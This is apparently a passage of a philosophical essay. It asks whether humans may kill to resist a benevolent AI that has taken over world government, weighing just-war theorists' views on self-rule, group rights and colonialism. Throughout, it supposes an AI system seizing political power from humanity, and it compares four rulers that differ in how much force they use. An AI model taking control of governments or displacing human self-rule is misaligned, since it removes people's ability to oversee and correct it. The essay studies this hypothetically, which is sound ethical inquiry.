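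Steinhoff accepts the wide test but thinks defensive wars can pass it. Societies build bridges and allow private cars, knowing that some people will die as a result. He imagines a country in which 100,000 unconscious patients a year lose a nose, an ear or a finger that an injection could save. The injection kills one patient in 10,000. A law requiring doctors to give it would cause about ten deaths a year but would still be reasonable, because each patient would be accepting a small risk for a larger benefit. Steinhoff thinks people can reasonably accept a risk of death for political freedom in the same way, and that a few citizens with an extreme fear of death should not have a veto.

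The comparison works less well for resistance to a benevolent ruler, because nearly every patient would want the injection. Many people under the ruler might prefer to keep their health, income and safety, even without an extreme fear of death. McMahan suggests a way to account for such disagreement. If the people of ancient Melos had voted unanimously to fight Athens, even with no hope of winning, their own deaths would not have made fighting wrong. But real populations are never unanimous, and children can't consent. McMahan would therefore count the expected deaths among a country's own people, but give them less weight the more popular support the war had. If most people were content under the AI, the deaths that resistance provoked would count almost in full.

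### Whether the ruler would take more later

A victim who surrenders may also be in danger later. Locke argued that a person may kill a thief who uses force to get her into his power, because she has no reason to think that he will stop at her money. McMahan accepts a weaker version of this argument, that lesser aggressors may have hidden aims or that an easy success may encourage them to demand more. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Jeff McMahan on What Rights Can be Defended by Means of War* reports that he takes this risk into account but still holds that people may resist lesser aggression only within limits.

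McMahan thinks a large occupying garrison may be enough to create a presumption that the aggression is really of the major kind. He makes an exception for the Falklands, because Argentina's generals would have had to be insane to abuse the islanders and turn world opinion against themselves. An AI that ran every police force and power station would have more power over people than any garrison, and there would be no outside government to restrain it.

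Lazar thinks that later threats provide a weaker justification than threats to kill resisters, because they are more speculative. It is also harder to hold today's soldiers responsible for harm that someone else may do years from now. Hurka similarly distinguishes causes that are sufficient to justify war from causes that only add to the justification. Having weapons that a country might misuse is not a sufficient cause for war against it. On this view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but once Iraq had invaded Kuwait, disarming it became a legitimate further aim. Likewise, an AI's ability to do terrible things would not by itself justify a war against it, though it could strengthen a case that had another basis.

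A benevolent ruler will never turn on people, but those living under it might not know this. Hurka distinguishes objective proportionality, which depends on a war's actual effects, from subjective proportionality, which depends on its likely effects given the evidence. If people had good reason to fear the ruler, their resistance might be subjectively but not objectively proportionate. This would show that their mistake was reasonable, but not that people may resist a ruler they know to be benevolent.

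### Four rulers

Suppose first that the AI will kill anyone who resists, including people who peacefully block the entrance to a data centre. This is a coercive threat, so Lazar's circularity objection does not protect the ruler. People may block the entrance, and if the ruler attacks them, they may defend their lives. It may also be permissible for them to act before the attack, provided that this would not lead to too many other deaths. But people in the original case keep their rights to life and protest, so a ruler that kills peaceful protesters is not fully benevolent. The argument is therefore strongest against a ruler that differs from the one in the original case.

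A ruler that shoots only when people shoot first is closer to the original case, and the circularity objection applies to it. Its readiness to use force also barely distinguishes it from an ordinary government. Steinhoff describes police officers who protect a citizen's coin collection from armed robbers. The officers need not hand over the collection, and if the robbers persist, the officers may use deadly force to defend their own lives. Both groups are ready to shoot, but only the officers have a right to act as they do. Whether the AI is more like the officers or the robbers depends on whether it has any right to govern, not on its willingness to shoot.

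A gentler ruler never shoots at anyone and only restrains people painlessly. Suppose Dorota, the school cook, breaks into the bus depot with bolt cutters. A machine holds her arms until she drops the cutters, then lets her go. Like the mugger who holds his victim still, this ruler never threatens her life, and it will not escalate however hard she struggles. Steinhoff could correctly say that it has violated her control of her own body, but a few minutes of restraint seems far too little to justify a killing. Longer detention would be different. McMahan counts captivity for a significant or indefinite period among the harms that people may kill to prevent, and he does not regard an occupation with indefinite martial law and curfews as lesser aggression. If the ruler locked up saboteurs for years, they could again claim to be defending a vital interest.

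The gentlest ruler does not use force. If Dorota cuts the cables, it repairs them, and if she smashes a server, another takes over. The ruler will not attack at T2 whatever she does at T1, so the conditional-threat argument does not apply. Killing the ruler's engineers would be even harder to justify if doing so could not remove the ruler, because their deaths would achieve nothing.

All four rulers have taken the same political powers from people, yet by this argument, people have less reason to fight the gentler ones. If people may use lethal force against a ruler that never uses force itself, the justification has to come from the loss of those powers.

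## Whether each person's share in self-rule is worth fighting for

Reductivists count only what a takeover does to individuals, so they have to say how much a person loses when she loses her share in government. The loss can seem very small. In Saki's novel *When William Came*, written just before the First World War, Germany has conquered Britain, and as McMahan reads the book, the only noticeable difference is that the Kaiser sits in the royal box at the opera instead of the King.

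The seventh premise of Lazar's argument is that nobody's purely political interests are vital. He says a full defence of this premise would require a theory of well-being, which he does not offer. He relies on two examples instead.

### Scotland and the polling station

Lazar's first example, Scottish independence, shows that losing control of a territory is nothing like being kidnapped or killed. But if Scotland became independent, an English voter would keep her own vote, and the Scots would gain the power that Westminster lost. When an AI takes over, no group of people gains the power that the others lose.

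Lazar accepts that people who live in an invaded territory have more at stake. They may care deeply about their homes and homeland, though a purely political invader would let them stay in both. They may also lose the vote. To test how much losing the vote matters, he imagines that a woman has an accident outside a man's house on election day and blocks his way to the polling station. It seems very unlikely that he would be justified in harming her to clear the road. Even if this happened at every election, so that he never voted again, Lazar thinks it would be wrong to harm her, since she is innocent, and even more clearly wrong to kill a bystander as a side effect. He concludes that even long-term loss of the vote cannot justify killing innocent people.

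This verdict does not seem to depend entirely on the woman's innocence. Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *Dignity, Self-Respect, and Bloodless Invasions*, describes a villain who points a pistol at a voter and threatens to kill him if he votes. The voter can vote and live only by shooting the villain first, and Bazargan-Forward thinks that killing her for this purpose would probably still be disproportionate.

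However, neither voter loses everything people would lose under the AI, because their neighbours still vote. A man who can't reach the polling station can argue with his neighbours, write to a representative who needs their support, and ask for a postal ballot. When Dorota helped save her bus route by eleven votes to nine, she had one vote in twenty and could try to persuade the nineteen colleagues who had the others. Under the AI, she could still persuade people, but they couldn't decide anything either.

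In one way, the polling-station example makes the loss look worse than it would be under the AI. The man has to live under laws his neighbours make without him, while Dorota and her neighbours have all lost the same powers.

A better test would set one innocent person's life against everyone's ability to vote. Suppose a man has collapsed against the controls of a machine. Moving him will kill him, but if he stays there, nobody anywhere will ever vote again. Lazar's principle forbids moving him, however many voters there are. Some people who agreed with Lazar about the blocked road will hesitate here. They may think that small losses add up, or that something besides individuals' losses is at stake. A standard reductivist can accept only the first explanation.

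### Whether losing self-rule can ruin a life

Some reductivists would reject the seventh premise and say that a share in self-rule is a vital interest. Fabre claims that a minimally decent life requires political control, as part of a broader view that a person may kill to protect whatever such a life requires. On this view, according to *Toward a Collectivist National Defense*, a person may also defend herself against people who unlawfully enter her home or grossly interfere with certain kinds of valuable property.

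*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* objects that it is ad hoc to claim that every bloodless invasion makes people's lives less than minimally decent. The objection is stronger in the case of the benevolent ruler, because if Dorota's comfortable life under it is not even minimally decent, then neither was the life of almost anyone under a good king.

Fabre answers the bloodless invasion by distinguishing two kinds of just cause, not by using this claim. A wide just cause permits people to resist without killing, even if they foresee that the aggressor will respond with lethal force. If he does, his response gives them a narrow just cause, which permits them to kill him. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* replies with the case of Vincent, who shoves a trespasser, Alex. Alex draws a knife and lunges at him. Vincent may now kill Alex, but only to save his own life, and ending the trespass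 is a side effect. Likewise, Fabre's soldiers may kill to protect themselves but not to protect their country's independence. An AI that never attacked anyone would never give people a narrow just cause. Fabre accepts a similar result for human invaders, holding that their victims have no just cause for war if the invaders would threaten nobody's life during or after the conquest.

In a 2008 article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, Antony Lamb argued against Rodin that the loss of self-government is in itself a serious harm to individuals' well-being, and that people may use lethal force to prevent it even if nobody's life is in danger. Most people already accept that a victim may kill to escape a kidnapper, even one who would not injure her. But a kidnapper controls nearly every hour of his victim's day, whereas a change of government may leave people's daily lives much as they were.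 Lamb's account also treats self-rule as one part of well-being among others, so other benefits might outweigh its loss. This causes little trouble when a conqueror offers nothing in return, but the AI offers a great deal.

Bazargan-Forward argues that the debate has focused too much on political rights. People also have an interest in self-respect, which means being able to see their own lives and identities as worthwhile. Many bloodless invasions threaten it by imposing norms that make it harder for people to live recognisably meaningful lives. Bazargan-Forward considers this interest vital enough that protecting it can justify a war that kills innocent people. The argument is still reductivist, because self-respect belongs to individuals.

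This argument probably doesn't apply to the benevolent ruler. Bazargan-Forward concedes that a conqueror could violate political rights without damaging anyone's ability to live a meaningful life, and the AI seems to be such a conqueror, since it leaves the churches, choirs and newspapers alone. A few people, such as a judge or a lifelong campaigner who could no longer change any law, would still lose what gave their lives meaning. That is a real loss, but people also lose a vocation when an industry closes, and hardly anyone thinks they may kill to keep it open.

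A defender of the vital-interest view might compare the AI with an intruder. McMahan imagines one who moves into a person's home indefinitely and tells her how to run her affairs. If she could get rid of him only by killing him, it seems plausible that she may do so. But McMahan denies that a foreign government does this to people. It doesn't move strangers into their homes, and if it did, the aggression would arguably be too invasive to count as lesser aggression. The AI is even less like the intruder, because Dorota has more control over her household than she had before.

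People have also died for the right to vote, which suggests it matters enormously to them. Norman points out that a cause may be worth dying for without being worth many other people's lives. McMahan agrees that if a person rightly believes something is worth dying for, this is some reason to think he may kill someone who wrongly threatens it. But it does not follow that he may kill 10,000 people for it.

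### Adding up small losses

Other reductivists, such as Frowe (2015) in *Can Reductive Individualists Allow Defence Against Political Aggression?*, grant that political interests such as sovereignty are not vital but deny that reductivism must forbid wars of national defence to protect them. Reductivists who take this position don't have to exaggerate how much each person loses, but they must justify war partly on other grounds, such as the aggressor's threats, the need to deter others, or the number of victims. The gentlest AI ruler threatens nobody, and once it governs the whole world there may be no one left to deter, so the number of victims would have to provide most of the justification for resisting it.

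To test whether small harms to many people can add up to justify killing, McMahan imagines a man who maliciously inflicts a barely perceptible pain on each of a thousand people. Killing him seems disproportionate, even though it is the only way to stop him. McMahan compares this man with the philosopher Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers". A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer inflicts a thousandth of every victim's pain. Every victim is in agony, though no torturer does much to any of them. McMahan thinks it is permissible to kill all the torturers if that is the only way to help the victims.

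Each torturer does exactly what the malicious man does, but the torturers all have the same thousand victims, so the small pains combine into torture. A thousand malicious men acting separately would cause one slight pain to each of a million people. McMahan concludes that someone who does only a little harm to each of many people can be liable to lethal force only if he contributes to a harm that is serious for some individual and killing him is part of what significantly reduces that harm. McMahan does not specify how serious the harm must be, but he thinks the threshold may be considerably lower than torture.

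He admits that this view has a peculiar consequence. Suppose one man adds a slight pain to the agony of a thousand people, while another inflicts the same slight pain on a million people who are otherwise comfortable. The second man causes a thousand times as much pain in total, but only the first can be liable to lethal force. Someone who thinks totals matter may take this as a reason to reject the threshold.

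The engineers who keep an AI ruler running resemble the harmless torturers in that each contributes a little to a loss that everyone suffers. The people under the AI would also far outnumber the engineers, and McMahan thinks that a high ratio of victims to aggressors makes defence easier to justify. But on his view the ratio matters only if each person's loss is above the threshold, so a reductivist still has to address how serious that loss is, however many people share it.

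Lazar objects to adding up lesser interests even when there is no threshold. The innocent people a war kills are numerous too, and he doubts anyone can confidently weigh such different interests against each other. He also can't think of a case outside war in which many lesser interests together justify killing innocent people. If there is none, a reductivist who adds up such interests is using a principle that applies only to war, which reductivism was supposed to avoid.

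Bazargan-Forward has a partial answer. Soldiers' job is to help one another achieve the war's aims, so each is complicit in what the others do. Each might then be responsible for violating the political rights of millions of people, and together these violations might make him liable to lethal force. If so, it may not matter that each soldier contributes so little. But civilians killed as a side effect of the resistance are not complicit, and Bazargan-Forward considers their deaths the more serious obstacle to justifying resistance to a bloodless invasion.

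### A complaint without a net loss

None of these replies accounts for what the AI gives people. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds 10 units to each person's welfare through better health, income and safety, and takes away 3 through the loss of political agency. Whether the gain makes up for the loss depends on what kind of value self-rule has.

If self-rule matters only because it contributes to welfare, each person is 7 units better off and nobody has a complaint. Counting more people makes no difference, because the ratio of gains to losses is the same for a population of any size. Eight billion people, for example, have lost 24 billion units and gained 80 billion.

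The same calculation undermines what McMahan calls a Combined Justification, which adds a lesser-evil justification to the target's liability. Suppose death harms its victim by 1,000 units and each engineer is liable to 400 units of harm. If resisters kill ten engineers, they must justify the remaining 6,000 units as a lesser evil. Against an ordinary conqueror who harms eight million people by 3 units each, they could cite the 24 million units of harm prevented, assuming that such small harms can be added up. But removing the AI would leave each person 7 units worse off, so the killings would not prevent a greater evil.

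Someone who accepts the welfare view could say that each person loses 12 units, not 3, when they lose self-rule. The description of the case allows this, because "better off" there excludes any value self-government may have. Each person would then be 2 units worse off on balance. But it is hard to believe that Dorota, who might not notice the change for months, loses that much, and harder to believe it of people who never voted. The loss is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. Those who lost only 1 unit would have no complaint, and a war would put their gains at risk. Even those who lost 12 would be only 2 units worse off overall, which is a poor reason to kill anyone.

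A different reply is that the AI could have run the hospitals and left the parliaments alone. Dorota would then have gained 10 units and lost nothing, so she can complain that the AI took 3 units from her needlessly. This complaint is better because it compares the AI's rule with an alternative the AI had. But it fails if the gains depend on the AI having the final say. If they don't, Dorota is complaining that she got a smaller benefit than she might have had, and people do not usually think they may kill for that.

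Things look different if each person has a right to a share in self-rule. Before the AI took over, Dorota had put off a knee operation. Suppose a surgeon offered to do it for free and she refused, but he sedated her and operated anyway. She gained 10 units from a working knee and lost 3 from a scar and a week in bed. The surgeon can't answer her complaint by pointing out that she is 7 units ahead, because she had a right to decide whether to make that exchange. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking her, but not if she has already validly refused. Benefiting someone can therefore justify acting without her consent when she can't give it, but it doesn't normally justify overruling her.

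If a share in self-rule is a right of this kind, the AI has wronged people who are better off under it, but it doesn't follow that they may kill to stop it. The operation is a persuasive example partly because the surgeon cut into Dorota's body, and nearly everyone thinks people may use lethal force to prevent serious bodily injury. Suppose instead that her brother-in-law takes over her savings without permission and doubles them. He has still wronged her, and she may change the password and take the account back. But she may not shoot him, even if nothing else would work, because her right to control her savings is not important enough to kill for.

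The operation also differs from the AI's rule because Dorota alone has authority over her knee, but she never had sole authority over the government. If the council had voted eleven to nine against her bus route, she would have had no right to overrule it. So whatever right the AI has violated would have to be a right to take part, on the same terms as everyone else, in making the decisions that bind them all, rather than a right to get her way or to live free of other people's decisions.

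This right helps to explain why the polling-station example seems to miss something. The woman in the road stops a man from using his vote, but she doesn't take it from him, and he has no complaint against her, whereas the AI has abolished the vote. The example may still be a good guide to how much a vote is worth, and Bazargan-Forward's case of a villain who does violate the voter's right suggests that it is. A reductivist could justify killing only if losing the right were serious enough for each person taken separately, whatever she gained and however many others had lost the same thing. The examples give good reason to think that people could keep such a right despite the AI's generosity, but much less reason to think that losing it is serious enough to justify killing. They make a stronger case for refusing to cooperate, or for taking back control without hurting anyone, than for killing.

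The right also differs from Dorota's right over her knee in how people can give it up and regain it. She can give up her own complaint by agreeing to the AI's rule, but not her neighbour's. If nine in ten people agreed, the other 800 million would still have one. Dorota could get her savings back by herself, but these people could not exercise their right alone, even if it belongs to them as individuals. They could regain a share in governing the world only if human institutions again made decisions for everyone, including the billions who preferred the AI.

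## Political communities as holders of their own rights

People under the AI could regain a share in government only by acting together, but a reductivist can treat this as a fact about how they exercise their individual rights. If the community has a claim of its own, as collectivists think, then adding up what each person gains and loses under the AI misses that claim, and a community might have a complaint against a ruler that had made nobody worse off.

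*The Moral Importance of Winning* (Lazar, 2010) distinguishes two versions of this idea. On the weaker version, members' small interests in sovereignty can add up to something worth killing for. Lazar thinks no individualist can accept this. On the stronger version, the group has an interest in governing itself that no sum of its members' interests could equal. Lazar is more sympathetic to the stronger version than most philosophers are, but he concedes that most liberals reject it.

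### Walzer's common life

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) bases the right of national defence on what he calls the common life of a political community. *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) explains the idea more fully in reply to four critics. People who live together for generations develop shared habits, loyalties and institutions. Borrowing an image from Edmund Burke, Walzer compares their relationship to a contract among the living, the dead and the unborn, though he says the contract is only a metaphor. In his view, citizens have a duty to defend this common life, and they owe that duty to each other, not to the government, which is merely their instrument.

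Foreigners have not lived through a community's conflicts or felt its loyalties, so Walzer thinks they must presume a "fit" between the people and its government, meaning that the government is in keeping with the people's own traditions. They must also presume that citizens would resist an invasion. Either presumption can be wrong. If nobody resists, Walzer thinks the invasion is a lesser crime than aggression, or no crime at all, and if a clear majority welcomed it, it would be odd to accuse the invaders of anything.

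This view is not obviously collectivist. In *Distributive Justice, Human Rights, and Territorial Integrity*, Benbaji treats Walzer as a leading statist, which he defines as someone who believes that a legitimate state has moral rights to sovereignty that could be violated without violating any individual's rights. But Walzer says that the community's claim gets its force from the rights of living men and women to belong to a historic community and to work out its political forms among themselves. He argues that a foreign intervention in Nicaragua in 1978 would have violated both the right of Nicaraguans as a group to shape their institutions and each Nicaraguan's right to live under institutions shaped in that way.

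Walzer therefore seems to think that each individual holds the right, but that it is a right to something only a community can produce. A reductivist could accept this much. The problem is that Walzer also uses the right to protect states that violate their citizens' other rights.

### The charge that Walzer protects tyrants

Luban, in *Just War and Human Rights* (1980), argues that states' rights derive from human rights, so foreigners have a duty of non-intervention only towards legitimate states. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, his rejoinder to Walzer, he calls the unified nation-state a myth that hides class conflict, violence and repression. Charles Beitz, another of the four critics, objected that states now depend on each other too much to count as separate arenas of political life. He later pointed out, in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), that Walzer uses "fit"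 inconsistently, sometimes for what outsiders must presume, sometimes for the test of whether a government is legitimate, and sometimes for a fact about governments that are not legitimate at all.

Walzer replies that his critics confuse whether a government is legitimate at home with whether foreigners may invade. He thinks a government's own people should judge its legitimacy, and they may rebel against a tyranny or decide to put up with it. Foreigners must usually act as if the government were legitimate. He makes exceptions where a nation within a larger state is fighting for its freedom, where another foreign power has already joined a civil war, and where a government is massacring, enslaving or expelling masses of people.

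Walzer uses Nicaragua to argue that an early foreign rescue can stop a people from shaping their own government. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they won over the new allies they needed by making fairly explicit commitments about the government they would set up. Luban thought foreigners should have rescued the rebels in 1978. Walzer answers that the rescuers and whichever faction they preferred would then have determined the new government's character.

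Part of this reply depends on the ignorance of foreigners, and that part would not work against an AI that understood each country's history better than any citizen did. But Walzer also argues that rights distribute the authority to make decisions. A person's right to run her own life bars even well-meaning officials from running it for her, though they might do it better, and he thinks a community's right protects its political choices in the same way. He asks who would decide when to enforce human rights by war, and imagines that in future it might be "global bureaucrats". His objection is about their authority, so it would apply even if they were never wrong.

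Walzer gives an example close to the benevolent ruler case. He imagines a country called Algeria, where revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but end up with a repressive military and religious regime that has deep roots in Algerian culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if added to the water supply. They would forget their old political and religious culture, feel no loss, and build a state that respected civil liberties and treated women as equals. Walzer thinks this state would be much better, but he is certain the Swedes should not use the chemical.

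After drinking the water, Algerians would still govern themselves but would lose the beliefs and loyalties that made their politics Algerian, whereas the AI ends people's self-government and leaves their minds and traditions alone. The chemical also alters each person's mind without her consent, which may explain most of our horror at it. An individualist can object to that without mentioning communities. To isolate the community's claim, one would have to imagine that the Swedes left everyone's mind as it was and ran Algeria well from Stockholm. Walzer would still object, because he thinks people have a right to take part in their country's political development, but the example would be much less persuasive.

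Walzer also designed the example to exclude the use of force, so it cannot show that Algerians may kill to stop the Swedes. Emerton and Handfield (2014) argue in *Understanding the Political Defensive Privilege* that a community has a right to fight for its political organisation only if it satisfies two conditions. It must be justified in putting its own members in danger (Endangerment), and its political organisation must be valuable enough to justify exposing attackers to potentially lethal harm (Force).

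A presumption that people identify with their government might be enough to establish Endangerment, since the decision to fight would then in some sense be their own. It does not establish Force, because people can identify with institutions that are worth very little. Emerton and Handfield conclude that if Walzer wants to defend states that are neither liberal nor extremely tyrannical, he has to claim that collective political life is actually valuable enough to weigh against individuals' interests, rather than just treat those interests as secondary.

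### What it means for a group to have a right

People use "group right" for at least three different things, and they lead to different verdicts on the AI.

A group may have a right because it is an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organisation can have aims and beliefs and act on them, and that its beliefs need not match those of most of its members. For example, three councillors might agree to keep a bus route only if enough people use it and the council can afford it. The first thinks both conditions are met. The second thinks enough people use it but the council can't afford it, and the third thinks the reverse. A majority then believes each condition is met, but a majority would also vote to scrap the route. The council would contradict itself if it followed the majority on every question, so it needs a procedure that sometimes gives it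 a view most of its members reject.

This is a good reason to treat the council as more than a list of councillors, but not to think that its survival matters for its own sake. List and Pettit hold that nothing is good unless it is good for individuals, and they would settle which rights a group should have by looking at the effects on people. A reductivist can accept group agents on these terms, but she can't accept that a parliament has interests of its own that could outweigh somebody's life.

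Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), explains group rights without assuming that groups are agents. He holds that a group has a right to a public good if its members' combined interests in that good are enough to impose a duty on others, although no single member's interest would be. For example, the combined interests of a city's residents in clean air may be enough to require a factory to close, even if one resident's interest is not. Raz thinks national self-determination is a right of this kind. He later defended it with Avishai Margalit, in an argument that Beitz describes as instrumental because when and how a nation may exercise the right depends on its circumstances.

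Reductivists can accept Raz's account too, since it refers only to individuals' interests. But a set of interests can be strong enough to impose a duty without being strong enough to justify killing, and a reductivist who inferred a justification for killing from the duty would face all the difficulties of adding up small losses. Raz's account also leaves the AI a good defence, because if people's interests ground the right, their interests in health and safety also bear on what the AI ought to do.

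Finally, individuals may hold a right that they can exercise only together, as workers do when they strike. Each person's right to take part in government could be of this kind. Reductivists have no reason to object to such a right, because only individuals hold it. McMahan goes a little further in a 2005 article that Lazar quotes, saying that even the most reductive individualism must take account of collective self-determination, and of wrongs that have "a collective as their subject". In a passage that Emerton and Handfield quote, Fabre takes the stricter view that self-determination has value only to the extent that it promotes some aspect of individuals' well-being.

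Suppose a rich patron takes over Dorota's choir. The patron pays for a better hall and a singing teacher, and all thirty singers enjoy themselves more, but she now picks the conductor and the music. She ought to have asked first, and the accounts differ on whose consent she needed. If the choir is an agent with a right of its own, a vote under its rules settles the matter, even if the result is twenty to ten. If each singer has a right to help run the choir, the ten who voted against might still have a complaint, since it is not clear that a majority may permanently give up everyone's vote. On Raz's account, the vote is evidence of what the singers want, but the patron's duty depends on how much running the choir matters to them all.

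The same disagreement would arise if a majority of humanity voted to hand government to an AI. People who believe in group agents would have the weakest grounds to object, because the group would have ended its own rule by its own procedure. This is awkward for anyone who hoped a group right would protect self-government better than individual rights can.

Now suppose that all thirty singers freely agree to the patron's offer. It is hard to see what complaint the choir could still have. Walzer might point to future singers, who never agreed, but they are individuals too. So a group can apparently have a complaint when no member is worse off, because its members may be wronged even as they benefit, but it is much less clear that it can have one when no present or future member is wronged.

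### What could make the claim worth killing for

Even a genuine complaint may not justify war. Emerton and Handfield call a community's permission to fight for its political standing the political defensive privilege. This privilege would allow a people to use force against a mere change of government, and a state to use force to keep empty land that it governs. They think that liberal cosmopolitans, who value communities only for what they do for individuals and their rights, cannot explain the privilege. Suppose that a liberal state invades another and sets up equally just institutions. If citizens valued their old state only because it respected their autonomy, they have no reason to fight, since the new one respects it equally. If they say they chose the old state, Rodin's comparison with companies applies, since people choose to join those too. If they appeal to their particular traditions,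 illiberal states can make the same appeal.

A liberal can justify resisting the AI more easily than resisting this invader, because citizens would still vote and hold office under the invader's institutions but not under the AI. Emerton and Handfield allow that liberal states might at least defend themselves against a change to an illiberal form of government, and rule by an AI that nobody can dismiss looks like such a change, even if people keep their personal rights. But this argument relies on the value of each person's share in self-rule, and the liberal would still have to show that this value is great enough to satisfy Force.

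Emerton and Handfield's own answer, which they call prosaic statism, is that states have value only because of what they do for people. In the modern world, states do more than other institutions to keep people safe and fed. Institutions also help determine what people's interests are. Free choice of occupation, for instance, matters more in an industrial economy than among subsistence farmers. Replacing a government therefore tends to harm people, partly through the fighting and the resistance that follows, and partly by damaging the institutions they have built their lives around.

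This theory gives little support to people who want to resist a benevolent ruler, and it may even support the ruler. Emerton and Handfield say that a benevolent absolutism could have the political defensive privilege if its people are better off under it than they would be after an outside intervention to replace it. They are discussing foreign intervention, but their reasoning is about well-being and seems to apply to rebellion too. It also implies that the case for resistance weakens over time, because people who grew up in a democracy may need political power to live well in a way that their great-grandchildren, raised under the AI, would not.

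Benbaji explains a state's right to defend its territory without addressing what independence is worth. He asks why the United Nations Charter lets a state defend its borders by force even if they are unjust and protect nothing important, yet forbids some wars that might otherwise be just. In one of Luban's examples, the people of a poor, dry country are starving while a rich neighbour with plenty of rain refuses to help. The poor country might have a just cause for war, but the Charter does not allow it to attack. Benbaji argues that states have accepted a fair contract that benefits them all. Each gives up the right to strike first, whether to prevent a distant threat or to obtain a fairer share of resources, and gains a right to defend its territory.

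Such a contract makes sense among states that have no government above them and are in a broadly symmetrical position. Neither condition holds under a single AI that governs the world. The AI is not a party to the contract, and if it gained power as ministries handed over their work, it never sent an army across a border. Benbaji's theory may also weaken the case for resisting. Lazar's eighth premise was that we should reject any theory that forbids fighting a purely political aggressor. If Benbaji is right, people may accept this premise because a rule permitting such resistance is useful to states, not because self-government is worth killing for, and their conviction would then be poor evidence about whether they may fight an AI ruler.

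Christopher Kutz argues for a different kind of collectivism, which concerns how people act more than what they defend. In his view, people act together when each intends to do their part in what the group does. In *The Difference Uniforms Make* (2005), he argues that acting together politically can change the moral character of what each person does, and that this helps explain why we don't punish soldiers for killings that would otherwise be murder. This might be a reason to treat organised resisters as enemy fighters rather than criminals. But Kutz's idea doesn't show which side has a just cause, because people can act together politically for bad ends, and the AI's engineers and clerks also intend to do their part in a common project.

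Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, defends reductivism by arguing that every appeal to collective action tacitly depends on individual morality. He is answering Lazar's argument about why soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians on the unjust side. Underwood thinks Lazar's appeal to collective action works only because of a principle about individuals: when somebody has to suffer harm, it should fall on the people most responsible for the situation. Under this principle, even a slightly responsible person can be liable to be killed if every other way of distributing the harm would be worse. Underwood thinks political self-determination either doesn't matter in war or doesn't matter enough to override this principle.

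His argument is about who should bear the harm in a war that already has a just cause. He assumes that defence against unjust aggression can be a just cause, so he does not show that individual morality can explain why independence is worth defending. His principle also does not make the AI's engineers liable to be killed. It applies when harm is unavoidable, but nobody has to die if people do not resist the AI. Resisters could use the principle only if the loss of self-rule were itself a grave enough harm, which is the point in dispute.

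### Lazar's requirements

Lazar thinks reductivism fails, so he sets out what a theory that treats war as a special case would have to do. It must first identify goods worth killing for beyond the individual interests immediately under threat. These might be the long-term interests of people everywhere, the interests of a group as such, or something valuable apart from anyone's well-being, such as a community's justice or solidarity. A collectivist doesn't have to believe that groups literally have interests, because she can say instead that it is good in itself when certain groups flourish.

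The theory must also explain why it is important to preserve an arrangement in which one community controls one territory. This requires explaining why political communities are valuable, why they should be independent, and why they should govern themselves in this place and not another. The question about place hardly arises for humanity as a whole, since the AI governs everywhere. The question about independence is harder than usual, because if a community is valuable for being just, and the AI makes it more just, independence must matter for some further reason. Lazar suggests that a community's achieving things like justice in its own way may have distinct value. He does not argue for this claim, but a defender of human self-rule would probably need it.

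A theory of national defence must also allow people to be partial to their own community. If Canada were a much better political community than the United States and invaded Alaska for its oil, Lazar thinks most people would still allow Americans to fight back, just as they would allow a badly run country to resist annexation by a rich neighbour. On this view, once a community is valuable enough, its members may fight for it because it is theirs. This seems to support human resistance to the AI, since humanity could prefer its own flawed institutions to better ones that are not its own. But many of the people Americans killed in a war with Canada would be Canadians, whereas the engineers, clerks and hospital patients who might die in a war against the AI belong to the same humanity as the resisters. Partiality towards humanity therefore gives no reason to count their lives for less.

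Lazar adds two restrictions. The theory must either explain why the ordinary rules about killing stop applying in war, which he thinks is very difficult to do, or include those rules and show what can override them. It must also avoid terrible implications in peacetime. People have justified some of the worst atrocities in history by claiming that a collective good can override individuals' interests, and Lazar regards separating the idea from that record as a profound challenge in itself.

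A smaller case is also a problem for the collectivist. Imagine that, before the AI arrived, the Polish parliament had abolished Dorota's district council and merged the district into a larger one. The district would have lost its self-government on local matters, perhaps without making any resident worse off. Its residents might protest or go to court, but nobody thinks they may kill the officials who carried out the merger. A collectivist can answer that the residents still had a vote in the larger district and in Poland, while people under the AI have none anywhere. That difference is real, but it concerns what each resident has left, so a reductivist can appeal to it equally well.

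## What is wrong with being governed well by an outsider

After the merger, Dorota's neighbours would still have governed their larger district together with other Poles. Most colonial subjects had no such share in their government, and most people now think that ending colonial rule was a moral triumph. Much of the wrong in colonial rule was murder, forced labour and theft, which the benevolent AI does not commit. But if even a kind and competent empire would have wronged its subjects, the AI may wrong people in the same way.

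### Whether good government is enough

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) describes what she calls an instrumentalist explanation of why colonial rule was wrong. It holds that colonial peoples had a claim to govern themselves because their rulers treated them unjustly. This explanation fits the Congo Free State, King Leopold of Belgium's private colony. His officials held men's families hostage until the men delivered enough wild rubber, and up to half of the population died.

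The philosopher Allen Buchanan, Stilz's main example of an instrumentalist, thinks a government may rule if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect those rights. In his view, a people gains a right to self-determination only as a remedy for serious and persistent injustice. If an AI protected everyone's life, liberty and livelihood, there would seem to be no such injustice to remedy.

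Buchanan adds two conditions that could count against the AI. To be fully legitimate, a government must use the institutions for democratic authorisation where they exist. It is also not legitimate if it came to power by unjustly displacing a legitimate state. Stilz points out that the second condition does not follow from Buchanan's concern for human rights. If it is wrong to displace a legitimate government even when the newcomer would protect rights just as well, something other than protecting rights must explain why.

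Some colonial reformers wanted to make empire just rather than end it. In 1919 the League of Nations set up mandates, under which colonial powers were supposed to govern certain territories for the benefit of the inhabitants. A commission read the powers' annual reports and publicised abuses. If these reforms had worked perfectly, an instrumentalist would have to say the colonies no longer had any claim to independence. Stilz thinks most people would reject this. Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, also rejects it, and compares such an empire to a slave owner who treats his slaves kindly.

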